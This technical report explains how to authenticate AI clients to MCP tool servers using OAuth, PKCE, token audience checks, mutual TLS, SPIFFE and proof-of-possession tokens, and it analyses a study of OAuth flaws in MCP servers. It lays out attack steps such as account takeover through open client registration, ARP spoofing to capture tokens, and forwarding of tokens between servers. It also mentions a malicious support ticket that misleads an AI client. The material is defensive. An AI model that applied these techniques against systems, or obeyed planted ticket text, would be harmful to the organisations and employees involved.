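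4. To redeem the code, the client sends the verifier. The authorization server repeats the calculation and issues a token only if the results match.

The challenge in the example was computed from the verifier `dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk`. A program that has seen the challenge and the code can't work out the verifier from them. PKCE also has an older method, `plain`, in which the challenge is the verifier, so anyone who reads the login address learns the verifier. MCP clients must use `S256` wherever they technically can, and must stop if the authorization server's description doesn't list any PKCE methods.

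PKCE matters more for AI clients than for ordinary websites because a desktop application can't keep its own password secret from the people who install it. Only the PKCE verifier shows that the program redeeming an authorization code is the one that requested it.

### Who sent the code

An AI client that uses many tool servers may deal with several authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. Suppose the employee adds a hostile tool server to the client. The client opens the login page of the attacker's authorization server, which redirects the browser to `login.example.com` with a request for access to the orders server. The employee logs in on the familiar page, and the code returns to the client. The client has recorded the attacker's server as the issuer for this login, so it sends the code and the PKCE verifier there. The attacker can now exchange both for an access token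 at `login.example.com`.

To prevent this mix-up attack, the authorization server adds its address to the response in a value called `iss`. The client compares `iss` with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser and discards the code if they differ. Model Context Protocol (2026) introduced the check as a low-overhead defence against an attack that is more common when one client uses many servers.

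Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* requires a client to reject a response without `iss` only if the authorization server has announced that it sends one. Otherwise the client proceeds without `iss`, which leaves a gap in the protection. Authorization servers "should" send `iss` for now, and a later version is expected to change this to "must".

### Inside the token

After the exchange, the client repeats its original call with the token in the `Authorization` header, where the static key was before. Many authorization servers issue tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which contain readable data and a digital signature. The orders server might decode this one:

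```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "aud": "https://orders.internal:8000/mcp",
  "client_id": "https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465700
}
```

The last two values are times in seconds since the start of 1970. The authorization server issued this token at 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026, and it expires at 10:15. `aud` (audience) names the server that may accept the token, and `scope` lists what the client may do.

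Anyone can type such a text, so the orders server first verifies the signature with the authorization server's public key. Then it tests the contents:

| What arrives at the orders server | Test that fails | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The token above, at 10:05, to look up an order | None | The tool runs |
| The same token with `scope` altered by hand | Signature | 401 |
| A token from `https://login.attacker.example` | Issuer | 401 |
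| A token whose `aud` is the tickets server | Audience | 401 |
| The token above, at 10:20 | Expiry | 401 |
| The token above, at 10:05, to cancel an order | Scope | 403 |

A 403 error means that the token is genuine but doesn't grant enough access. The server should name the missing scope in its reply, for example `orders:write`, so that the client can ask the employee to grant it. The client should also request the scopes it already has, so that it doesn't lose them. Its tokens therefore tend to gain scopes over a workday, and one stolen in the afternoon may give the thief more access than one stolen in the morning.

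A valid token gives the orders server much better evidence than a static key. It shows that the company's authorization server gave this application the right to read orders at this server on behalf of employee 17 until 10:15. It doesn't show that the application sent the token. If the meeting-room screen obtains a copy, it can pass every test in the table until the token expires, unless the authorization server has tied the token to a key that only the application holds.

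Short lifetimes limit that risk. The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens so that the employee doesn't have to log in every 15 minutes. For desktop applications, the server must replace the refresh token at each use, so a stolen copy soon stops working or the server detects the theft when two parties try to use the same token.

The token also doesn't show that the employee wanted this particular call. Dissanayaka notes that OAuth records consent once, while an agent may then make hundreds of calls that the user never pictured. In the earlier example of the false reply in a support ticket, the releases server would have received a valid token.

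### One client, many servers

Client machine 3 uses the tickets server and the releases server. If both servers trust the same authorization server, tokens for either one have the same issuer and pass the same signature check. An intruder who controls the tickets server receives a token with every call machine 3 makes to it, and can forward that token to the releases server.

The releases server prevents this by checking the token's audience, which names the tickets server. Without that check, only the scope might prevent it, and servers that use general scopes such as `read` and `write` would lose that protection too. Dissanayaka calls this kind of audience confusion the most common exploit in production, but gives no count.

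When the client requests a token, it must name the server it intends to call in the `resource` value of the login address, and repeat that value when it exchanges the code. MCP clients must send `resource` even to an authorization server that doesn't support it. Such a server may issue a token without a usable audience, which the tool server then has to reject. The company should therefore test its authorization server before switching on OAuth, because afterwards it will be tempting to get rid of the error by switching off the audience check. Giving all four tool servers one shared audience, such as `internal-tools`, would be no better than switching off the check.

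### Why the token stops at the tool server

The orders server may need to call another service, such as a parcel company's delivery-tracking system. MCP forbids it from attaching the employee's token, which it already has, to that request, a practice known as token passthrough.

The parcel company's tracking system could accept the token only by ignoring that the token's audience is the orders server. It would then also accept tokens stolen from the orders server or its logs. A client could send the same token directly to the tracking system, bypassing any limits or records on the orders server. An investigator at the parcel company would see requests in the employee's name but couldn't tell which program had sent them.

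Under Model Context Protocol's rules, the orders server must obtain a separate token from the authorization server that the tracking system trusts. This prevents a stolen token meant for the orders server from also working on the tracking system. However, if the orders server obtains the new token in its own name, the tracking system can no longer identify the employee behind a request, and the orders server again acts with one set of rights for everyone. To preserve each employee's separate rights, the orders server has to get a token for each employee and keep the tokens apart.

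The rule does not affect the orders database, which accepts a password and does not support OAuth. The orders server alone controls what employee 17 may do there.

### From no rules to the July 2026 revision

MCP gained these rules in less than two years. The first version left authentication out of the core specification and let clients and servers agree on their own methods.

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
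|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | None defined |
| 2025-03-26 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; clients and servers should support dynamic registration |
| 2025-06-18 | Separate authorization server, protected resource metadata and the `resource` value |
| 2025-11-25 | Client ID Metadata Documents recommended; clients can request further scopes step by step |
| 2026-07-28 | Clients check `iss` and tie credentials to their issuer; dynamic registration deprecated |

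In the examples in the March version of Model Context Protocol (2025), the tool server was also the authorization server, so a developer publishing a few tools might also have had to write a login system. Parecki (2025), from the identity company Okta, wrote that under the June version, tool servers no longer issue tokens or handle logins. A company could now use its existing login system for its tool servers.

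The July 2026 revision of MCP mostly closed gaps. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, finds no fundamentally new concept in it, only established OAuth practice applied to agents. One typical rule is that if a tool server switches to a different authorization server, the client must not present the new one with the ID and secret it got from the old one.

Dynamic registration still works, but according to Model Context Protocol, a future version will remove it. The protocol's *Key Changes* requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so dynamic registration will stay in the specification until at least late July 2027.

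### Optional, with mandatory parts

Many accounts describe OAuth as compulsory in MCP. A comparison by the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts to house agent standards, lists OAuth 2.1 as "a requirement" of the July release. Zhou and colleagues say it has been the mandatory framework for HTTP since March 2025.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification includes the sentence "Authorization is **OPTIONAL** for MCP implementations." This sentence was in the specification in March 2025 and remained through each revision, including the final text of 2026-07-28. It was still on the protocol's own site on 31 October 2026.

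The confusion is understandable, because the same document is full of requirements marked "must". They apply only to those who choose to support authorization. An HTTP server that does so "should" follow the OAuth rules, and one that follows them "must" check the audience of every token. In practice, this means:

| How the orders server treats callers | Does the specification permit it? |
|---|---|
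| Runs tools for anyone | Yes, though it recommends authentication |
| Requires a static key | Yes, though it recommends OAuth |
| Uses OAuth but accepts tokens meant for other servers | No |

A buyer who reads that a product "complies with MCP 2026-07-28" therefore still doesn't know whether it requires a credential.

### Agents without a user

A program that checks for late orders overnight has no employee present to log in or give consent. OAuth has a shorter procedure for such programs, called the client credentials grant. The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mentioned this grant for an agent that checks a particular shop's stock, and MCP now offers it as an official extension.

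The program proves its own identity to the authorization server, with a secret or by signing a message with a private key, and receives an access token. This flow uses no browser, authorization code or PKCE. The orders server checks the token as before, but `sub` now identifies a program instead of an employee. If the token's scope is too narrow, no user is present to approve a wider one, and the program may abandon the request.

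The program's secret is also a static credential, and a thief who copies it can request tokens until someone revokes it. This is still better than sending a static key to the orders server, because the program sends the secret only to the authorization server. An intruder who takes over a tool server gets a token that expires within minutes and works nowhere else.

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

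In the standard flow, each user decides which applications may use which servers. That suits people sharing their own data. In a company, however, a new employee has to approve each server separately, and the security team can't see or overrule those choices. An employee may also connect a private account to a work tool by mistake. Frequent prompts can lead to what the Agentic AI Foundation calls "consent fatigue", in which users approve requests without reading them.

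Parecki (2025), in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*, proposed that the company's identity provider, the system behind its staff login, should decide instead. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced on 18 June 2026 that the resulting extension was stable. It works as follows:

1. The employee logs in to the AI application with the staff login, and the application receives an ID token, which states who the employee is.
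2. The application asks the identity provider to exchange this for an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant), a signed statement for one tool server's authorization server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as the employee's groups and role, and either issues the ID-JAG or refuses.
4. The authorization server checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry of the ID-JAG and issues an ordinary access token.

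If the company allows the employee at machine 3 to use only tickets and releases, the identity provider rejects the application's request for the orders server at step 3. The employee never sees a consent page. This also removes an opportunity for attackers to trick people into approving a request, provided the authorization server no longer accepts the standard flow.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an administrator can withdraw an employee's access centrally, with immediate effect. This is true for new tokens, but a tool server that checks only a token's signature and contents cannot learn of the change, so it accepts an access token issued a minute earlier until that token expires. The company should keep token lifetimes short here too.

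Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic's Claude applications and Visual Studio Code supported it at launch, as did servers from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Both the client and the server must enable it, and it doesn't help a tool server that doesn't check tokens.

### Flaws in working OAuth servers

Zhou and colleagues tested how well 119 public MCP servers implement OAuth. They watched the traffic between a normal AI client and each server, then changed single values, such as the callback address, to see whether the server would reject the change. Their program raised 379 alerts, and after checking each by hand they confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one in every server.

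| Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Lets anonymous callers register any callback address | 114 |
| Accepts requests without PKCE or with `plain` | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user the callback address | 72 |
| Accepts a callback address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 |
| Requires PKCE from the client but omits it towards another service | 12 |
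| Trusts a callback address hidden in `state` | 7 |
| Accepts an authorization code twice | 6 |
| Uses a missing or predictable `state` | 3 |

(The rows add up to 335, ten more than the paper's total, so one of the figures must be slightly off.) Of the 119 servers, 115, or 96.6%, had at least one flaw in registration, meaning that they accepted arbitrary callback addresses or unregistered IDs. An attacker can use the most common flaw to take over an account:

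1. The attacker registers a client with a callback address on the attacker's own website and receives a genuine client ID.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the real login page, with that ID in it.
3. The victim logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorization server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token.

PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the process and so has the verifier. Client ID Metadata Documents help only partly. An attacker can publish one too, but only on a domain the attacker controls, and an authorization server can restrict access to domains it trusts. Zhou and colleagues reported this type of attack on a server for error-monitoring data, one of the cases behind the nine CVE numbers they obtained. They did not take over anyone's real account.

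The 119 servers are a small and unusual part of the 2,428 OAuth servers that the researchers had found:

| Stage | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Use OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertise dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Not a duplicate (387 removed) | 731 |
| Do require authentication (32 removed) | 699 |
| Testable (573 removed) | 126 |
| Wait for the user before responding (7 removed) | 119 |

The researchers kept only servers with dynamic registration because they couldn't register by hand with all the others. This affects the headline figure, since a server without dynamic registration can't let strangers register a callback address. Even if 96.6% of all 1,118 servers with dynamic registration had a registration flaw, they would number about 1,080, or 44% of the 2,428. The share could be higher only if the remaining servers often accepted unregistered IDs.

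The 573 untestable servers introduce another bias. Of these, 207 failed during the connection or the test, 50 did not support registration, and 316 had strict company access controls and may well have been among the better-protected servers. The results are therefore strong evidence about public servers that let any client sign up, but weak evidence about a company's internal servers with registered clients and an established login system. The results also predate the July 2026 revision.

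Nearly all of these flaws occur in the steps before a token is issued. None of the nine types involves how the tool server checks the token, so the study does not show how many servers would accept a token issued for a different server.

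## Mutual TLS between AI clients and tool servers

An access token lets the orders server check its callers, but it gives a caller no way to check the server. Suppose the server requires a token and still uses plain HTTP. An intruder on the meeting-room screen can't run its tools, so the intruder poses as the server instead:

1. Client machine 1 has a call for 192.168.1.20 and asks every machine on the segment which of them has that address.
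2. The screen replies with its own hardware address. ARP, the protocol for these questions, has no authentication, so client machine 1 accepts the reply.
3. Client machine 1 sends the call to the screen, with the employee's token in it.
4. The screen keeps the token and returns an invented result, or forwards the call to the real server and alters the answer.

The token's audience doesn't help here because it is the orders server, where the intruder will present the token. The invented result goes into the model's context and can lead to harmful calls, like the false reply in the support ticket.

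Some network switches can block false ARP replies, but an intruder may also tamper with the name lookup, or take over the real server's address when that server crashes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six national cyber agencies wrote together, warns that attackers could read, alter, replay or spoof the messages between agents and their tools, but it cites no incident.

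### What ordinary TLS prevents

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) is the current specification of TLS 1.3. It was published in July 2026 as RFC 9846, part of the numbered series in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards. If the orders server uses TLS, the screen can still attract the connection but can't complete it, because it doesn't have the private key for the `orders.internal` certificate. The client ends the connection before sending the token.

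This works only if the client checks the certificate. Public certificate authorities (CAs), the services that sign certificates, don't issue them for names ending in `.internal`, so the company has to run its own CA and install the CA's root certificate on each client machine. Without that root certificate, every connection fails with an error. In a Node.js client, setting `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` removes the error by turning off certificate checking, so the client will accept the impostor again.

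The client must check both the name on the server's certificate and the issuer. The tickets server also has a valid certificate from the company's CA, so an intruder who controls it could pose as the releases server to any client that checks only the issuer. The IETF draft *Workload Authentication Using Mutual TLS* (Salowey and Rosomakho, 2026) requires a client that connects by hostname to reject a certificate without that hostname, even if it is otherwise valid.

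Ordinary TLS doesn't identify the client, so another device on the network can present a stolen token to the real server. With mutual TLS, the client must prove on each new connection that it holds the private key for its certificate. The key never crosses the network, so an impostor or a compromised tool server can't collect it the way it can collect a token.

### The handshake

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys and identify themselves. With client certificates, the handshake between client machine 1 and the orders server runs as follows:

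1. The client sends `ClientHello`, which contains a random number, a temporary public key and the name `orders.internal`.
2. The server replies with `ServerHello`, which contains its own random number and temporary public key. Each side combines its own temporary private key with the other's public key and arrives at the same secret. From here on, both encrypt everything.
3. The server sends `CertificateRequest`, which asks the client for a certificate, and then its own `Certificate`.
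4. The server sends `CertificateVerify`, a signature made with its certificate's private key, and `Finished`, a checksum that only a holder of the shared secret can compute.
5. The client checks the server's certificate, name and signature, and stops if any of them is wrong.
6. The client sends its own `Certificate`, `CertificateVerify` and `Finished`.
7. The server checks the client's certificate and signature. Only then does it read the first HTTP request.

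The signature ties the certificate to this one connection. In step 6, the client signs

```text
64 spaces
+ "TLS 1.3, client CertificateVerify"
+ one zero byte
+ hash(all handshake messages so far)
```

The hashed messages include both random numbers and both temporary keys, so a recorded signature fails on any other connection. The screen can't read the traffic by relaying messages either. If it substitutes its own temporary keys, the client and the server hash different messages, and the signatures don't match. If it leaves the keys alone, it can't decrypt the data it passes on.

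TLS lets a client answer the certificate request with an empty message, and the server then decides whether to continue. Salowey and Rosomakho say that a server which bases permissions on certificates must require one during the handshake. In Node.js, that takes two settings:

```js
https.createServer({
  key, cert,                  // the orders server's own identity
  ca: companyCA,              // issuer it trusts for clients
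  requestCert: true,          // default: false
  rejectUnauthorized: true
}, handler).listen(8000, '192.168.1.20');
```

If `rejectUnauthorized` is `false`, Node.js passes the request to `handler` even when the caller has no valid certificate. Developers use this setting to return a readable error page, but if the handler doesn't check `req.socket.authorized`, the server will run tools for any caller even though it requests certificates.

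The orders server, set up as above, meets these callers:

| What the caller presents | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| No certificate | The server requires one |
| A certificate that the caller signed itself | Chain: it doesn't lead to a trusted issuer |
| A copy of client machine 1's certificate without the private key | Signature |
| Client machine 1's certificate and key, after the expiry date | Validity period |
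| The meeting-room screen's own company certificate | None |

### Why a valid certificate permits nothing

The screen in the last row is a realistic case, because many companies give every device a certificate so that it can join the Wi-Fi or the VPN. If the orders server trusts the same CA, all 39 neighbours pass the handshake. The company has then done considerable work without restricting access any further, and has gained only a log that names the clients.

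The server therefore needs a list of the names it accepts and of what each may do. TLS can't apply such a list to individual tools, because the tool's name arrives later, inside the HTTP request. The server program has to take the verified name from the TLS connection and compare it with the call:

```js
const allowed = {
  'spiffe://example.internal/ai-client/1': ['query_orders'],
  'spiffe://example.internal/ai-client/2': ['query_orders', 'cancel_order'],
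};

const caller = nameFromCertificate(req.socket.getPeerCertificate());
const tools = allowed[caller] ?? [];
if (!tools.includes(call.params.name)) return res.status(403).end();
```

A caller that isn't on the list gets an empty set of tools, so the server refuses the screen even though the screen's certificate is genuine. The six agencies also recommend that organisations keep a registry of trusted agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any key that isn't in the registry.

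The names in the code consist of a trust domain, `example.internal`, and a path. If the orders server also trusts a partner company's CA and compares only the paths, the partner can issue itself a certificate for `/ai-client/1` and gain client machine 1's rights. Salowey and Rosomakho therefore require a server to keep a table of which CA may issue certificates for which trust domain, and to reject a certificate if its CA isn't listed for the trust domain in its name. They also require the server to reject any certificate with more than one such name, since two programs could otherwise read different names from it.

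Partial matches are risky too, because a rule that accepts every name starting with `ai-client/1` also accepts `ai-client/17`. *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by allowing a wildcard only after a slash.

### How a program gets its name

The names in the example follow SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a set of open standards for identifying running programs. A SPIFFE name is a workload identity, a verifiable name for a running program rather than for a person or a machine. It has the form `spiffe://<trust-domain>/<path>`, which looks like a web address, but the trust domain isn't a hostname and a browser can't open it.

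The distinction matters on client machine 1 because a certificate for the machine would cover the browser, the AI client and several containers that all run on it. In their draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, treat an AI agent as one more workload and require it to have exactly one such name. They call SPIFFE "widely deployed and operationally mature" and see little reason to invent something new for agents.

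Before an issuer gives a program a certificate, it needs evidence of which program is asking. A password would only move the problem, because someone would have to store the password on the machine. SPIFFE systems collect evidence from the machine's operating system and platform instead, a process known as attestation. In SPIRE, the reference implementation, it works like this:

1. An administrator registers a rule, for example that the program `/opt/ai-client/app`, running under the account `aiclient` on client machine 1, is `spiffe://example.internal/ai-client/1`.
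2. A helper process on client machine 1 proves the machine's identity to the central issuer, for instance with a one-time code or a document from the cloud provider.
3. The AI client connects to the helper through a Unix domain socket. It presents no credential.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end, which account it runs under and which file it started from. The process can't forge these answers.
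5. If they match the rule, the helper creates a new key pair, the issuer signs a certificate for it, and the AI client receives both.

The relevant lines of the certificate might read:

```text
Not Before: Dec  5 09:59:50 2026 GMT
Not After : Dec  5 11:00:00 2026 GMT
Extended Key Usage: TLS Web Client Authentication
Basic Constraints: CA:FALSE
Subject Alternative Name: URI:spiffe://example.internal/ai-client/1
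```

The second-to-last line means that the program can't use its certificate to sign other certificates. The extended key usage limits the certificate to client use, so its holder can't use it to pose as a tool server. SPIFFE certificates often allow both client and server use, as in the example that Schwenkschuster and colleagues print. In that case, only the name distinguishes a client from a server.

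If an attestation rule checks only the account, the untrusted game running under the same account can get the AI client's certificate from the helper. Adding a hash of the program file to the rule helps with compiled programs. But for a client written in Python or JavaScript, the file that the operating system reports is usually the interpreter, whose hash is the same for every script it runs.

Attestation also doesn't verify what the program is doing. An AI client that has read a malicious support ticket is still the registered program, and its certificate is still valid. Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never have access to the client's credentials, so that no text can make the model reveal them.

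### Renewal and revocation

A SPIFFE certificate typically lasts about an hour. Schwenkschuster and colleagues print one that is valid for one hour and ten seconds. Someone who steals the key of such a certificate can use it for about an hour at most, compared with up to a year for a one-year certificate.

No administrator could renew certificates at that pace by hand, so the helper process renews them automatically, well before they expire. This prevents the common accident in which everyone forgets a yearly renewal, but it makes the tool servers depend on the issuer. Expired credentials can therefore still cause downtime, although Kasselman and colleagues argue that automatic renewal removes that risk. If programs renew halfway through the hour and the issuer fails, the first certificates expire after 30 minutes, and after an hour no client can call any of the four servers.

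An hour can be too long to wait for a certificate to expire. A CA can revoke one early by adding it to a published list or by answering queries about its status, but servers have to check that information. Salowey and Rosomakho require this check without prescribing a method, while Kasselman and colleagues regard short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation. The difference hardly matters for the company, because the orders server consults its own list of clients on every call. If an administrator deletes `ai-client/1` from that list, the next call from client machine 1 fails, even if its certificate is still valid.

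TLS checks a certificate only when a connection begins. A client that opened a connection at 10:59 can go on using it after its certificate expires at 11:00, perhaps for days, unless the server closes it. TLS 1.3 also lets a client resume an earlier session for up to seven days without presenting its certificate again. Servers that rely on certificates lasting an hour should limit how long connections stay open, and either switch off resumption or check the original certificate's expiry date when a client resumes a session.

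Short certificate lifetimes don't protect against theft of the CA's own key. Salowey and Rosomakho point out that a thief with that key can impersonate any program for as long as servers trust the CA.

### When a proxy ends the connection

Many companies put a proxy in front of their servers, to spread the load or to manage certificates in one place. The proxy completes the TLS handshake with the client, decrypts the request and opens a second connection to the orders server. The orders server sees the proxy's certificate on that connection, or none at all, and so the proxy usually adds the client's name in a header:

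```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: orders.internal:8000
X-Client-Identity: spiffe://example.internal/ai-client/1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
```

Any program can send that header. If the meeting-room screen can reach port 8000 without going through the proxy, it can impersonate client machine 1, and the company's certificates provide no protection. Some proxies forward the whole certificate instead of the name, but this is no safer, because a certificate isn't secret and the header doesn't show that the sender holds the private key.

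Salowey and Rosomakho forbid decisions based on such headers unless another mechanism protects the headers. In practice, the orders server should accept the header only over a mutual TLS connection from the proxy itself, and the proxy should delete any copy of the header that a client sends. Even then, the proxy can act for every client, so an intruder who controls it can use every tool that any client may use.

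Kasselman and colleagues write that the client's TLS identity gets lost at proxies, load balancers, service meshes and some cloud platforms. They recommend that clients there also prove their identity inside the request, by signing data that the proxy passes on unopened. Access tokens can work this way too.

### A stolen token that fails

Two existing standards make a copied token useless on its own, by recording in it which key its user must hold.

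RFC 8705, from 2020, binds a token to a client certificate. When client machine 1 collects its token, it connects to the authorization server with its certificate, and the authorization server writes a hash of that certificate into the token, under `cnf` (confirmation):

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "aud": "https://orders.internal:8000/mcp",
  "scope": "orders:read",
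  "exp": 1796465700,
  "cnf": { "x5t#S256": "Hk3vT9..." }
}
```

Client machine 1 uses the token at 10:05. A badly configured program writes the request's headers to a log, and at 10:06 the intruder on the meeting-room screen copies the token from it. The screen then calls the orders server:

1. It connects with its own company certificate, and the handshake succeeds.
2. It sends the stolen token. Signature, issuer, audience, expiry and scope are all correct.
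3. The server computes the SHA-256 hash of the certificate on this connection and compares it with `x5t#S256`.
4. The two differ, and the server answers with the error 401.

If the screen presents a copy of client machine 1's certificate instead, it fails earlier, because it can't produce the signature in the handshake.

The hash covers the entire certificate, so a token tied to the old certificate won't work with the renewed one, even for the rightful owner. A client with hourly certificates has to fetch a new token with each new certificate. This is a small burden when tokens last 15 minutes.

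DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which RFC 9449 defined in 2023, needs no client certificate. The client generates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the token. With every request, the client sends the token and a newly signed proof, whose contents look like this:

```json
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://orders.internal:8000/mcp",
  "iat": 1796465100,
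  "jti": "b7c1e0...",
  "ath": "x9QeLm..."
}
```

The proof contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique number (`jti`) and a hash of the token. If the screen has only the token, it can't sign a proof with the right key. If the log also contains the proof, the orders server can recognise a repeat by its `jti`, or reject it a few minutes later because of its age. The proof travels in a header, so it passes through a proxy that ends TLS.

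DPoP fits MCP less well than it fits most web services. A DPoP proof covers a request's method and address but not its body. On an ordinary service, looking up an order and cancelling one use different methods or addresses, so a proof for the lookup can't be used for the cancellation. An MCP client sends every call as a POST to the same address, so a thief with a proof that the server hasn't seen yet could attach it to any tool call that the token's scope allows.

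To detect reused proofs, the server has to store the `jti` values it has accepted. If several copies of the orders server run behind a load balancer, they need to share these values, which is the kind of shared state that the July 2026 revision of MCP removed. DPoP also doesn't protect against the false server. An impostor on plain HTTP receives the token with a fresh, unused proof and can use both at the real server.

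Certificates could also replace the static secret that the company's overnight program, which has no user, currently uses to log in to the authorization server. Under the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues, the program could log in with its SPIFFE credential instead, so its settings would no longer contain a secret that someone could copy.

### Official advice and signed messages

Around the start of May 2026, six agencies published guidance recommending mutual TLS for every call between AI agents and from an agent to a service. Two of the agencies are from the United States, including the NSA, and the others are from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The recommendation goes much further than MCP's own rules, which don't require a tool server to check who is calling. The guidance has no legal force, and the agencies offer no measurements of how well it works.

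The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a client can't later deny having made a call. This reason is doubtful because the client's signature covers only the handshake. Both sides know the keys that protect the calls themselves, so the orders server could have written any entry in its log itself. The log may satisfy the company's own administrator, but it wouldn't prove to an outsider that client machine 2 cancelled an order.

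For that, the client has to sign the call. The agencies recommend this as well, elsewhere in the same document, along with a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. The NSA made a more specific proposal for MCP later in May. It notes that MCP leaves encryption and integrity to TLS and has no means of verifying either, and suggests adding signatures to the JSON message, with an expiry time and data that exposes repeats. MCP defines no format for this. An invented one could use the `_meta` block of the call:

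```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/expires": "2026-12-05T10:05:30Z",
  "com.example/nonce": "f3a94c...",
  "com.example/signature": "MEUCIQ..."
}
```

The orders server would verify the signature with client machine 2's public key and reject the call if it arrived after 10:05:30 or carried a `nonce` the server had already seen. A proxy that changed `query_orders` to `cancel_order` would invalidate the signature.

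The client and server must agree on one exact form of the JSON, because different spacing or field order breaks the signature, even if the change comes from a proxy reformatting the text. If the reply to a cancellation gets lost, the client must sign a new call to retry, and the server may carry out the action twice unless the call also contains an identifier for the action itself.

An alternative is to sign the HTTP request, and a general standard for this already exists. Kasselman and colleagues describe a version for programs with workload identities that signs the method, the path and a digest of the body, so the signature covers the tool's name and arguments. They add that the path doesn't include the host. All four of the company's servers may well use the path `/mcp`, so the client should sign the host too. Otherwise an intruder on the tickets server could try to forward a signed call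 to another server.

Both methods require changes to the client and the server. A signature protects a call only after the call leaves the client, because an intruder who controls client machine 2 can make its software sign anything.

### Drafts in progress

TLS 1.3, certificate-bound tokens and DPoP are published standards. The documents that apply them to AI agents are still Internet-Drafts, working papers that expire after six months unless renewed. The IETF group that does most of this work had no RFCs in June 2026. Its document list, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, included seven of the group's own drafts.

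Individuals have also written papers on authenticating agents. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) addresses platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement about each agent, and the agent exchanges it for an access token. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, by Ni and Liu of Huawei (2026), discusses how the WIMSE group's work could give agents their own identities.

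| Draft | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Salowey and Rosomakho, mutual TLS | Working-group draft, revised on 24 October; expires 27 April 2027 |
| Kasselman and colleagues, agent authentication | Adopted by the wimse group, which replaced it in September with a draft of its own |
| Schwenkschuster and colleagues, SPIFFE login for OAuth | Working-group draft, revised in June; expires 17 December 2026 |
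| Carleton, many agents on one platform | Individual draft from August; expires 4 February 2027 |
| Ni and Liu, identities for agents | February revision expired on 1 September |

The group can adopt a draft to work on without agreeing with its contents. This draft has already changed in substance. The March version had a chapter on attestation, but by July the draft instead called for a looser assessment of the agent and its surroundings, with no prescribed method. The company can use mutual TLS and SPIFFE today without waiting for these drafts, but a product advertised as having "IETF agent authentication" can't yet be based on a finished standard.

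### Desktop clients without certificate settings

Mutual TLS can be impractical because employees' AI applications often have nowhere to enter a client certificate. They typically let the user configure only a network tool server's address and perhaps a few headers. A token is text, so it fits in a header, but using a client certificate requires the application's TLS code to sign each handshake with the private key.

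The objection is fair as far as the settings go, but the application doesn't have to make the TLS connection itself. Nearly every desktop client can start a stdio server, and that server can be a small bridge that forwards each message over mutual TLS:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "orders": {
      "command": "mtls-bridge",
      "args": ["https://orders.internal:8000/mcp"]
    }
  }
}
```

The program `mtls-bridge` is hypothetical, but it would be short. It reads a message from standard input, adds the HTTP headers that MCP requires, posts the message over a TLS connection using the client certificate, and writes the reply to standard output. It should also verify the server's certificate so that the company doesn't have to rely on each application to check it. If the bridge listened on a localhost port instead of reading standard input, every program on the machine could use its certificate.

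Even with stdio, the certificate now identifies the bridge. Another program running under the employee's account can start the bridge as easily as the AI client can, and the orders server will receive the same name. To tell the two apart, the company would have to run the AI client under a separate account or in a sandbox.

The objection is stronger for AI applications that run in a vendor's cloud, because the company can't install a bridge there. If the vendor offers a client certificate at all, the certificate probably identifies the vendor, whose other customers may call from the same systems. The company therefore still depends on tokens to distinguish its employees from strangers. DPoP could strengthen the tokens, but only if the vendor implements it.

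### The allow-list on the segment

Once the three client machines have certificates or bridges, the company can give each tool server a list of the clients meant to use it. The orders server's list, for example, contains `ai-client/1` and `ai-client/2`. The four lists together have 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 entries, one for each wanted pair, and the effect depends entirely on them:

| What the four servers require of a caller | Pairs that can run tools |
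|---|---|
| Nothing | 156 |
| Any certificate from the company's CA, if all 40 machines have one | 156 |
| A certificate with a name on the server's list | 6 |

Of the 150 pairs that no longer work, 132 start from ordinary machines such as the meeting-room screen, and 12 are between one tool server's machine and another server. An intruder who takes over the tickets server still controls the help-desk system's key, but can't go on to the releases server.

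An intruder who takes over client machine 1 can still use the orders and files servers without stealing the private key. A security chip can keep the key from leaving the machine, but it will sign handshakes for whoever controls the machine, and the helper process will keep renewing the certificate every hour. The list of tools the machine may call limits the damage. Client machine 1 may call `query_orders` but not `cancel_order`, so the intruder can read orders but can't cancel them.

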